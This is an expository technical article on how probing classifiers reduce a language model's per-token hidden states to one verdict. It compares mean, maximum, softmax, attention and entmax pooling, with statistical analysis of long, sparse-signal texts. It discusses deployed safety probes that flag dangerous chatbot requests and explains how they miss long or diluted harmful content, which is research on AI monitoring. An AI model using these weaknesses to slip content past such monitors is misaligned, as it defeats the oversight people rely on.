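# Pooling over token positions versus reading a single token in probing classifiers

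## What a probe reads, and the rules for reducing many tokens to one answer

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts some property from the internal activations of a larger neural network. In language models, the property may belong to a single word, such as its part of speech, or to a whole text, such as whether a review is favourable or a request to a chatbot is dangerous. Only the probe is trained, while the large model's weights stay fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which found that a linear classifier separates the classes better at each deeper layer of a network. Probes are now also used for safety. *Building Production-Ready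 Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its public chatbot to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate vector for each. A label such as "dangerous" applies to the whole text, so anyone building a probe has to decide how to turn many vectors into one answer. The options range from reading a single token's vector to averaging the vectors of all the tokens.

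### Hidden states and linear probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to update every token's vector with information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), a hidden state typically contains several thousand numbers, and models typically have anywhere from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about eight million numbers at one layer, which the probe must reduce to a yes or a no.

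Which tokens feed into a hidden state depends on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other token, while attention in a decoder is causal, meaning that a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The best-known encoder is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Chatbot models are decoders and generate text from left to right.

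Belinkov writes f_l(x) for the representation of an input x at layer l, and defines a probe as a function g that maps f_l(x) to a predicted property. This is enough for part-of-speech tags, since each tag has its own hidden state. But the notation obscures a problem with text-level labels, where f_l(x) is a list of vectors whose length varies with the text, while an ordinary classifier takes a fixed number of inputs.

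Most probes are linear. Given a hidden state h, a linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant and the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up. A score above a threshold counts as a yes. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which passes s through the sigmoid function to get a probability between 0 and 1, and then adjusts w and b until the correct labels receive high probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of w, a common precaution against fitting accidents of the training set.

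Probes are kept simple because a more flexible classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned labels that only memorisation could reproduce. Non-linear probes tended to do well on these labels too, much more so than linear probes. Even when a linear probe does well, it shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it.

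### The rules

Agarwal (2026) notes in *PoolBench* that work on concept directions in decoders typically fixes one aggregation rule, most often the last token or the mean, without comparing it with others, so it is unclear how much of a reported gain comes from the rule. Her benchmark lists 19 rules, including averages over only the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens and over tokens selected by a grammatical filter. Most probe builders use rules from a much shorter list. In the formulas below, h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states of a text with n tokens, and sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b is the score of token j.

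Two rules read one position. BERT-style encoders place a special token, CLS, in front of every text, and a probe can read that token alone:

s = w·h₁ + b

The rationale is that CLS has no word of its own to represent and can gather information from the whole text. Devlin and colleagues used its final hidden state in this way for classification, though they warn that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, and a probe by definition leaves the model untuned. In a decoder the corresponding choice is the last token:

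s = w·hₙ + b

Only the final token's hidden state can include information from the whole sequence, which is why Hazenoot and colleagues describe it as containing a kind of summary. The token need not be an informative word, and in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* it was generally a punctuation mark.

Mean pooling gives all tokens the same say:

s = w·h̄ + b, where h̄ = (1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ

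Averaging over tokens suits properties that show throughout a text, such as an academic tone. Hazenoot and colleagues point out, however, that it dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens.

"Max pooling" is the name of two different rules. Hazenoot and colleagues use the first, which takes the largest value in each coordinate separately, assembles these values into a new vector c, and scores that:

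s = w·c + b

This preserves the strongest activation along each coordinate wherever in the text it occurred. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, use the second, which scores every token and keeps the highest score:

s = maxⱼ sⱼ

The second rule suits labels that mean "the text contains at least one such passage". Both forms respond to a single extreme value, which helps when that value is evidence for the label, but a chance extreme can produce a wrong answer.

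Several rules occupy the ground between mean and maximum. McKenzie and colleagues let a probe weight the tokens by its own scores:

s = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ)

The second expression is a softmax with temperature φ. The rule approaches the maximum of the scores as φ falls towards zero, and the mean as φ grows. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5. The rule is meant to favour high-scoring tokens without discarding the others.

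The same paper includes the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in every window of m neighbouring tokens and keeps the best window:

s = maxᵢ (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₘ₋₁)/m

With a window of 40 tokens, as in their experiments, a single stray word is less likely to determine the probe's answer, but a suspicious passage in a long, otherwise harmless text still can.

Attention pooling learns where to look separately from what to look for. It has two weight vectors, a query q that sets each token's weight and a value vector v that sets its score:

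s = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

A token can therefore get a large weight because of its role in the text, even if its own score is low. The result is a weighted average over tokens, although EleutherAI's *attention probes* presents the design as a way to avoid pooling. Larger versions use several queries, or a small neural network in place of q.

Compute hardly matters when choosing a pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token and an attention or softmax probe needs twice as many, while running the 70B model as a separate monitor needs about 140 billion.

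### Combining vectors or combining scores

Some of these rules combine hidden states and then score the result, while others score each token and then combine the scores. The same distinction exists in multiple instance learning, where each label applies to a whole "bag" of items. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, call the first approach embedding-level and the second instance-level. In their main application, the bag is an image of a tissue slide with one diagnosis, and the items are small patches of the image. A text is similarly a bag of tokens, although they assume that items are unordered and independent, whereas hidden states are ordered and depend on one another.

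For a linear probe with the mean, the order makes no difference:

(1/n) Σⱼ (w·hⱼ + b) = w·((1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ) + b

The left side of the identity averages the token scores, and the right side scores the average activation. McKenzie and colleagues describe their mean probe as using the mean activation, while their formula averages scores. Both are correct because the two are equal. The identity holds for any weights that sum to one, so once the attention weights are fixed, averaging the vectors, as Ilse and colleagues do, gives the same score as averaging the values v·hⱼ, as McKenzie and colleagues do. A linear mean probe also yields predictions for individual items, since its output is already a sum of token scores. This partly answers the complaint in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) that averaging embeddings before classification yields no such predictions. The paper's other complaint, that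 the average can lose information that distinguishes individual items, still stands.

With a non-linear probe, averaging the token vectors and then applying the probe generally gives a different result from applying the probe to each token and averaging the outputs. Ilse and colleagues distinguish the two, advising that the mean is a bad way to aggregate item scores but may work for building a joint representation. Their item scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a non-linear step comes before the averaging. Anyone reimplementing a published non-linear probe needs to check which order was used, and the paper does not always make this clear. Kramár and colleagues say that their MLP probe, a small multi-layer network, acts on the pooled or single-token vector, but their formula applies the network to every token and averages the outputs.

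For the maximum, the two orders can give different results even with a linear probe. If no weight in w is negative, the coordinate-wise maximum c scores at least as high as the best single token, because each coordinate of c is at least as large as that token's. Usually w has weights of both signs, and c can then score higher or lower than the best token.

### Four tokens, two coordinates

Suppose a model has hidden states with only two coordinates. The first rises with dangerous content and the second with signs of a harmless setting. The probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0, and answers yes when the score is above zero. A text has four tokens:

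| Token | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | −2 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 5) | −5 |

Only the second token carries evidence of danger, and the last token carries strong evidence of harmlessness. For attention pooling, we set v equal to w and try two queries.

| Rule | Score for the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First token (CLS position) | −2 | no |
| Last token | −5 | no |
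| Mean, of vectors or of scores | −1.25 | no |
| Coordinate-wise maximum, c = (4, 5) | −1 | no |
| Maximum of scores | 3 | yes |
| Softmax by own score, φ = 5 | 0.40 | yes |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of 2 | 1 | yes |
| Attention, q = (1, 0) | 2.60 | yes |
| Attention, q = (0, 1) | −4.56 | no |

The two maxima differ because no token in the text has the vector (4, 5), which combines the second token's danger value with the fourth token's harmlessness value. The two attention probes give different answers because the first query puts 92% of the weight on the second token and the second query puts 89% on the fourth. McKenzie and colleagues show a real case like that of the second query. In one request, the value vector gave the word "jammer" a high score, but the query put more weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

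With a non-linear probe, the order of scoring and averaging can change the answer. For example, if the probe replaces negative scores with zero, scoring each token and then averaging gives (0 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75, which counts as a yes. Averaging first gives −1.25, which the probe replaces with zero, and that counts as a no.

Using the same weights and threshold for every rule is a little unfair, since in practice each rule gets its own, but no choice of threshold removes the disagreement. If a second text has four tokens that all score 1, the mean ranks it above the first text (1 against −1.25), while the maximum of scores ranks it below (1 against 3).

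### The rule in training and the rule in use

A probe can use one pooling rule in training and another when it gives answers. One technical reason to do this is that, under a maximum, only the highest-scoring token affects the training signal. Ilse and colleagues also warn that training on a maximum over item labels leads to vanishing gradients, meaning that the updates to the weights shrink towards zero.

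The exponential moving average probe, which Hoagy Cunningham, Alwin Peng and others proposed in 2025 and Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, can give opposite answers under its training rule and the rule it follows in use. It is trained as a plain mean probe. In use, it keeps a running average of the token scores, moving halfway from the old average to the new score at each token, and returns the highest value the average reaches. On the four tokens above, starting from zero, the running average goes −1, 1, 0, −2.5, so the probe returns 1, a yes. With the same weights, the training rule gives −1.25, a no. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues also takes a hard maximum in use, but not always during training.

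Other mismatches between training and reading are harder to see. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on probes that guard a chatbot against requests for help with weapons, applies softmax weights to each token's training error instead of its score, so the weighting affects what the probe learns but is not a rule for reading it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a direction fitted on mean-pooled hidden states to colour single tokens as more or less deceptive. The algebra of the mean permits this, but no token's score was checked on its own during training. The terms "mean probe" and "max probe" are therefore incomplete unless they specify whether the pooling applies to training or reading.

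### Measuring a probe

The most common measure in this literature is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Agarwal defines it as a probability:

AUROC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻))

where x⁺ is a random positive text and x⁻ a random negative one. A probe that always ranks the positive text higher gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing rules whose scores run on different scales.

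A monitor in use needs a threshold, which determines two error rates. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of positive texts that the probe fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of negative texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of both rates on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* fixes the false-alarm rate first, calibrating every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

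A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at the threshold used in practice. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on test sets unlike their training data, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison caught 55%. Unlike real traffic, the test sets were half positive. If one request in a thousand were high-stakes, a probe with those error rates would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes requests among 100,000 and raise 999 false alarms.

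## What theory predicts when few tokens carry the signal

A text of four tokens is too short to show the effect of length. In a text of several thousand tokens, chance variation among harmless tokens can hide one revealing token, and how badly this happens depends on the aggregation rule. A small statistical model lets us calculate the effect. Let xⱼ be the score of token j, and let s now stand for the standard deviation of the noise in those scores. In a negative text, every score is noise with mean zero, independent from token to token. In a positive text, evidence adds an amount d to k of the n scores, where k is small if the signal is sparse. The positions of these k tokens are not known in advance.

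### The mean dilutes a fixed amount of evidence

Averaging shrinks the noise. The variances of n independent scores add up to ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has a standard deviation of s/√n. But averaging shrinks the evidence faster, because the k raised tokens add kd to the sum and only kd/n to the average. The distance between positive and negative texts, in units of the noise, is therefore

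separation = (kd/n) / (s/√n) = kd/(s√n)

With k fixed, a text a hundred times as long has a tenth of the separation. If a single token stands 5s above the background, a height that Gaussian noise reaches about once in 3.5 million tokens, the separation is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 10,000. With Gaussian noise, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the √2 comes from comparing two noisy averages. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 at 100 tokens and 0.51, barely better than guessing, at 10,000.

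If k grows in proportion to n, the separation increases with length instead. Suppose one token in every hundred is raised by 5s. The separation is again 0.5 at 100 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens it is 5, and the AUROC exceeds 0.999. The separation stays constant if k grows like √n, rises if k grows faster, and falls if k grows more slowly.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study a vector version of the same model, in which tokens are vectors of Gaussian noise and a positive text has a fixed signal vector added to a few tokens at random places. They prove that the error of the best possible linear classifier on the mean vector depends only on the share of positives and the limit of kd/(s√n) as texts grow. If the limit is zero, even the best weights do no better than always answering with the more common label.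 A handful of signal tokens can therefore remain detectable from the mean only if their strength grows like √n.

### The maximum and its rising noise level

The maximum of the token scores keeps the whole of d. It also keeps the largest noise score, and the largest of many noise scores tends to be higher than the largest of a few. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of n Gaussian scores, in units of s, by (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. An older formula from Chen and Tyler (1999) agrees with it to within about 0.03 at the three lengths below. For one token raised by 5s, the two rules compare as follows:

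| Tokens in the text | Separation, mean | AUROC, mean | Expected highest noise score | AUROC, maximum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.5s | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 3.9s | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.9s | 0.75 |

The largest noise value among n tokens grows only roughly as √(2 ln n), so taking the maximum loses little over the first hundredfold increase in length. At a million tokens, the raised token exceeds all the noise in both texts about half the time. In the other half of comparisons, either text is equally likely to score higher, so the text with the raised token scores higher with a probability of about 0.75 overall.

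When the evidence is weak and widespread, the mean outperforms the maximum. If 100 tokens in 10,000 are raised by only 1s each, the mean has a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The highest of the raised tokens reaches about 3.5s, which is below the typical noise peak of 3.9s, so the maximum has an AUROC a little under 0.6.

Statisticians have studied this trade-off in detail for the closely related problem of deciding whether any of n noisy measurements has a non-zero mean. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the maximum with the sum of squares, which suits signals of unknown sign. To detect a single non-zero mean, the sum of squares needs a signal strength of about n^(1/4) and the maximum needs about √(2 ln n). With 10,000 measurements, one per token, these strengths are 10 and 4.3. The sum of squares is essentially optimal when more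 than about √n measurements carry signal (100 of the 10,000), and the maximum is optimal when fewer than about n^(1/4) do (10 of the 10,000). Between these thresholds, higher criticism can outperform both. It counts how many measurements exceed each of many cut-offs and compares the counts with what noise alone would produce.

The case against the maximum in the middle range assumes that all the non-zero entries are equally strong. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (Li and Fithian, 2020) lets the strengths vary and shows that the maximum is optimal whenever fewer than about √n entries carry signal, provided that very strong entries are at least as common as under a Gaussian distribution. Evidence in real text presumably varies in strength, from an outright request to a faint hint, so this result is more relevant. Li and Fithian also recommend a hybrid of the maximum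 and the sum of squares, which had high power in their simulations at every level of sparsity.

The results above apply to the maximum of scores, and theory is less favorable to the coordinate-wise maximum. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, measures how far a pooled vector lies from the vectors that matter for the task. By this measure, the coordinate-wise maximum is optimal only if exactly one vector matters and it has the largest value in every coordinate, which almost never happens when hidden states have thousands of coordinates. The mean is optimal if there are no irrelevant vectors, or if their average happens to equal that of the relevant ones. But Brothers measures how much information the pooled vector loses, and a probe that makes only a yes-or-no prediction can do well despite some loss.

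Evidence in text often comes as a passage rather than as isolated tokens, which favours the maximum of rolling means. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in 10,000 are each raised by 2s. The maximum of single scores tends to miss them, since the best of the ten reaches only about 3.5s, and the mean over all tokens has a separation of only 0.2. Averaging over a window of ten tokens reduces the noise to s/√10, so the passage scores 6.3 times the noise. The highest window of pure noise reaches at most about 3.9 times, because overlapping windows share most of their noise and so produce fewer extremes than independent scores. The window length has to roughly match the passage, though. With a window of 40 tokens, the length that McKenzie and colleagues used, the same passage scores only 3.2 times the noise at that length and no longer stands out.

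### A threshold set on short texts

Length also shifts the scores, so a threshold that suits short texts can fail on long ones even where the probe still ranks texts well. With mean pooling, the probe misses positives. For example, if a 100-token text contains a ten-token passage with each token raised by 5s, the text averages 0.5s, while a negative text averages zero. The noise in each average is 0.1s, so a threshold of 0.25s gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.6% each. Adding another 100 harmless tokens around the passage lowers the positive text's average to 0.25s, right at the threshold, and the probe misses half of such texts. At 1,000 tokens the average is 0.05s and the probe misses practically all of them.

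AUROC would not reveal this, since it is still 0.87 for texts of 1,000 tokens. A new threshold for that length would recover only part of the loss, because the separation has fallen from 5 to 1.6.

Under the maximum, the drift is towards false alarms. Each additional token is another chance for noise to cross the threshold, so a false-alarm rate of α on texts of n tokens becomes

1 − (1 − α)^(m/n)

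on texts of m tokens. A threshold of 3.72s gives 1% false alarms at 100 tokens and catches 90% of texts with one token raised by 5s. At 10,000 tokens, the same threshold flags 63% of harmless texts.

Testing many hypotheses at once raises the same problem, and the standard remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. To hold the overall false-alarm rate at α, the rate per token must fall to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n) (the Šidák correction), or to α/n (the Bonferroni correction) when nothing is known about how the scores depend on one another. Li and Fithian describe both as ways to set the threshold for a maximum. At 10,000 tokens, keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold of 4.75s, and the probe then catches 60% of the single raised tokens instead of 90%.

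Differences in text length can also inflate a maximum probe's AUROC. Suppose one text has 10,000 tokens, another has 100, and all their token scores are pure noise. The highest score is equally likely to be at any of the 10,100 positions, so the longer text has the higher maximum 99% of the time. If the positives in a test set are this much longer than the negatives, a maximum probe can therefore reach an AUROC near 0.99 without detecting any signal.

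### Softmax weights disperse

Attention pooling should avoid the choice between dilution and noise peaks by learning which tokens deserve weight. Suppose that one token's query score exceeds all the others by g, and that the other n − 1 tokens share the same query score a. The softmax gives the favoured token a weight of

e^(a+g) / (e^(a+g) + (n − 1)e^a) = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 8, e^g is about 2,981, so the favoured token gets a weight of 0.75 at 1,000 tokens and 0.003 at 900,000. The weight falls to one half when the number of other tokens equals e^g. Brothers derives bounds for the general case of k signal tokens with unequal scores. If the k tokens have the same advantage g, their combined weight is ke^g/(ke^g + n − k), which stays constant when k grows in proportion to n. So as texts get longer, softmax weighting, like the mean, keeps the signal only if the number of signal tokens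 grows in proportion.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no arrangement of the scores can prevent the dilution as long as the scores stay within fixed bounds. Let all scores lie between m and M, let δ = M − m be their spread, and let θ be the softmax temperature. The numerator of any weight is at most e^(M/θ), and the denominator is at least ne^(m/θ). No token can therefore have a weight above

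(1/n)·e^(δ/θ)

With δ and θ fixed, every weight falls towards zero in proportion to 1/n, an effect the paper calls dispersion. In one of its experiments, a small network with a single attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, the head concentrated its weights on the right item, but they became more uniform as the sets grew larger.

The advantage g has to grow like ln n to keep a token's weight constant. Keeping the weight at 0.75 requires an advantage of 8 at 1,000 tokens and 14.8 at 900,000. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues divides the scores by a temperature of 5, so the token scores themselves must differ by 40 and 74. The norm of the query vector limits how large these differences can get, so penalizing large query weights during training makes dispersion worse.

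The lemma's practical importance depends on the spread δ, and measured values vary widely. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found an average spread of 5.7 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and 5.8 across those of the larger Gemma 7B. At that length, a spread of 5.7 allows a single token a weight of at most about 0.07. But the widest head in Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.7, which is large enough to keep one token dominant in a text of any realistic length. A probe learns its own query, so its spread could be smaller or larger than those of the attention heads in these models.

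The theorem of Barnfield and colleagues is compatible with the lemma, although the two seem to conflict. In their model, softmax attention can reach zero error on very long texts if the signal exceeds √(2 ln n) noise units, which is 4.3 at 10,000 tokens. Their theorem allows the query to grow with n, so the softmax can become as sharp as needed for the length. The lemma assumes that the query stays fixed while the texts get longer, as happens when a probe is trained on short texts and used on long ones. A plain maximum also requires a signal of √(2 ln n), so in this model a perfectly tuned attention probe and a maximum can both detect a single token at about the same strength.

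Barnfield and colleagues' result depends on the softmax. When they replace it with a gate that gives each token a weight between zero and one independently of the others, the required strength returns to √n. But their gate has no adjustable offset, so every token with a score near zero gets a noticeable weight, and the weights of thousands of such tokens add up.

A probe can still rank texts correctly when the favoured token's weight is small. Suppose the token with g = 8 has a value score of 5s, and all the harmless tokens have the same query score. At 900,000 tokens, the favoured token adds only 0.017s to the result, but the noise in the average of the others has shrunk to 0.001s, so the positive text still ranks first. However, the same token added 3.7s at 1,000 tokens, so a threshold suited to that length misses the positive text at 900,000. As with the mean, errors shift towards misses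 as texts get longer.

In practice, harmless tokens have different query scores, which makes the ranking worse. If the query and the value vector respond to the same feature, a query-score advantage of 8 for a token at 5s implies that the query scores of harmless tokens have a standard deviation of 1.6. Harmless tokens that happen to score high then get extra weight, which lowers the AUROC at 900,000 tokens to roughly 0.7.

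Sharper weights generally leave more noise, because fewer tokens effectively contribute to the average. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026) study how fast an attention layer's output converges as its input grows. In BERT and the related encoder BigBird, they measured convergence on long real texts that was slower than the 1/√n rate of an ordinary average over n tokens. Their theory gives a rate of only 1/√(ln n) when the weights approach a hard maximum.

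A probe also has to learn its query from data. In the training procedure that Barnfield and colleagues analyse, all weights start at zero, so attention begins as mean pooling. The first gradient step weakly aligns the readout vector with the signal, and the second uses that alignment to move the query towards the signal. With enough training texts, the query lines up with the signal almost perfectly. With too few texts or badly chosen learning rates, it can stay misaligned or even point away from the signal, and attention can then have a higher error than mean pooling. The proof covers texts of a fixed length, and the simulations comparing test errors used ten tokens per text. These results do not establish that two steps are enough when only one token in 10,000 carries the signal.

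### Sparse weights escape dispersion

The lemma relies on a property of the softmax, which gives every token a positive weight. Thousands of tiny weights can then outvote a large one. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace the softmax with α-entmax, a function that can assign weights of exactly zero:

weight of token j = [(α − 1)zⱼ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1)), for α > 1

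Here zⱼ is the query score, the subscript plus means that negative values become zero, and τ is a cut-off that makes the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, the function approaches the softmax.

The case α = 2 shows how this avoids dispersion. Each token's weight is then zⱼ − τ, or zero if that is negative. If one token scores g above the rest and g is at least 1, the cut-off τ is 1 below the top score, so that token gets a weight of 1 and all others get zero, however many there are. If g is below 1, every token keeps some weight, but the favoured token's weight tends to g, not zero, as the text grows. For other values of α, the advantage needed for a weight of 1 is 1/(α − 1), which is 2 at α = 1.5. This advantage does not depend on n, whereas the softmax needs one that grows like ln n to avoid dispersion.

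The argument again treats the harmless tokens as equal. If their query scores are instead Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gap between the highest and the lowest grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n), as Vasylenko and colleagues note, and entmax at a fixed temperature eventually concentrates on too few tokens. Some of those will be harmless tokens that score high by chance. A rule sharp enough to avoid dilution is therefore vulnerable to noise peaks, as the maximum is, and its threshold tends to drift towards false alarms instead of misses. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pair of failures inside transformers. Soft attention with weights of bounded size becomes diluted as the text grows, while hard attention can concentrate on the wrong position. Training models towards sharper attention reduced errors on a simple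 memory task about tenfold but did not eliminate them.

Too much sparsity also hurts when many tokens are relevant. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a learned function of ln n before applying entmax, so that concentration can adapt to the sequence length. On a synthetic task of recalling associated items, which has a clear right answer, a model trained this way on sequences of 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens. They trained whole transformers with entmax inside, whereas a probe that applies entmax to frozen hidden states would depend on the contrast between tokens that the language model already provides.

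### Where hidden states depart from the model

Independence is the least realistic assumption. The tokens of a text share a topic, a language and a style, and attention mixes their hidden states. If the average correlation between two token scores is ρ, the variance of the mean is

s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

which never falls below ρs², however long the text. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but at 10,000 tokens it makes the noise in the mean ten times as large. The widespread signal from earlier, with one token in a hundred raised by 5s, then has a separation of 0.5 instead of 5. Dense signals still suit the mean better than sparse ones do, but added length soon stops helping.

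The maximum is less affected, since a common shift of 0.1s hardly matters next to a noise peak of 3.9s. Positively correlated scores also behave like a smaller number of independent ones, which lowers the peak. Li and Fithian count this robustness among the maximum's main advantages, because the false-alarm rate of higher criticism can be far off even under slight correlations.

The maximum is sensitive to the shape of the noise distribution. The mean of many scores is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of individual scores, but the highest score depends on how often extreme values occur. If the noise has exponential tails (a Laplace distribution) with the same spread s, the expected peak is about 3.2s at 100 tokens, 6.4s at 10,000 and 9.7s at a million. A signal token scoring 5s would therefore be below the expected noise peak by 10,000 tokens. When using a maximum, measuring the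 highest scores on long harmless texts is more reliable than extrapolating from a Gaussian formula.

A third departure from the model helps every rule, and the mean most of all. The model treats s as given, but s is the spread of w·h over harmless tokens, so it depends on w, which training chooses. If harmless tokens vary mostly along certain directions, a probe can pick a w at right angles to them and remove much of the noise. Raising d/s from 5 to 50 would bring the mean's separation at 10,000 tokens from 0.05 back to 0.5. Barnfield and colleagues' proof excludes this possibility because it assumes equal noise in every direction, so that changing the direction of w cannot reduce the noise. How much noise a real probe can remove depends on how much of it overlaps with the signal direction and on whether the training texts include the kinds of harmless token that occur in use.

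The number of hidden states that carry evidence, k, can differ greatly from the number of revealing words, because attention copies information between tokens before a probe reads them. Suppose a single word halfway through a text of 10,000 tokens adds a trace of 0.1s to each of the 5,000 tokens after it. The mean then has a separation of 5,000 × 0.1/100 = 5, while the maximum gains almost nothing from such small traces. A signal that is sparse in the words can therefore be dense in the hidden states, which reverses the ranking of the rules.

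The dispersion argument also limits this effect, because Veličković and colleagues show that it applies to the language model's own attention heads. If each later token gives the revealing word a weight proportional to 1/n, the traces of that word add up to a constant, and the mean's separation again falls like 1/√n. Heads with a wide spread of scores, such as the one with the widest spread in Gemma 7B, can still copy a single word strongly over long distances.

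## What one token position can hold in encoders and decoders

How much of a text a single hidden state can carry depends on which tokens feed into it and on what the language model was trained to do at that position. In an encoder, every position can use the whole text, so only training distinguishes a summary token from the rest. In a decoder, the causal mask limits each position to itself and the tokens before it, so positions differ in how much of the text they can use regardless of training.

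### Training makes CLS a summary

At each layer, every attention head at the CLS position takes a softmax-weighted average over vectors from all the tokens. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) therefore treats the CLS readout as a form of pooling, and argues that it dilutes the meaning of a text with many sentences, as mean pooling does. An attention probe computes a similar average, but it learns its weights from the labels, whereas the CLS weights come from the language model's earlier training.

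Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks. In the first, the model had to restore hidden words, which made up 15% of the tokens. Only those positions contributed to the training error, so this task did not directly train the final CLS state. In the second task, next-sentence prediction, the model had to use that state to predict whether one passage followed another. The second passage was the true continuation in half of the training examples and a random passage from the corpus in the other half. The model reached 97% to 98% accuracy on this task.

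In BERT's next-sentence prediction task, a random passage is usually about something else, so a CLS state that records whether two topics match should solve most of the task without recording whether a review is favourable or a request is dangerous. Devlin and colleagues cite this training as the reason for their warning about CLS without fine-tuning. A probe also tends to read single texts, which they describe as a degenerate pair with an empty second half. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to BERT's CLS state. Given the task, one would expect most of the context to come from around the boundary between the passages. The second passage also seemed to contribute more than the first.

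When Devlin and colleagues trained BERT without next-sentence prediction, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. Its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of single sentences fell only from 92.7% to 92.6%. Next-sentence prediction apparently taught BERT more about pairs of texts than about single ones. *RoBERTa* (2019), which retrained BERT with a revised recipe, found that performance stayed the same or improved slightly without next-sentence prediction, but its comparison also changed the input from pairs of passages to continuous blocks of text.

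Both sets of results come from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning retrains the CLS state for each new task, but a probe reads the state as pretraining left it. Without next-sentence prediction, pretraining applies no loss at the first position. Other tokens can still attend to that position, so its state is not arbitrary, but nothing trains it to summarise the text. There is therefore less reason to trust the first token of a frozen RoBERTa than that of a frozen BERT, even if RoBERTa performs better after fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that even BERT's CLS state discards useful context that other tokens and intermediate layers still encode.

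### Five tokens under a causal mask

In a decoder, the first position cannot summarize the text because its state depends only on the first token. In a text of five tokens, the second state depends on two tokens, the third on three, and only the fifth on all five. The first token can influence all five states, while the fifth can influence only its own. A mean over the states therefore counts early tokens more often than late ones.

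A toy model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose half of each state comes from its own token, carried forward by the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The other half is an equal average over all the tokens seen so far:

hᵢ = ½xᵢ + ½·(x₁ + … + xᵢ)/i

where xᵢ is the input vector of token i. After one such layer, the five tokens have these shares:

| Token | States it can influence | Share of the mean | Share of the last state |
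|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 22.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 17.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 14.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 12.0% | 60% |

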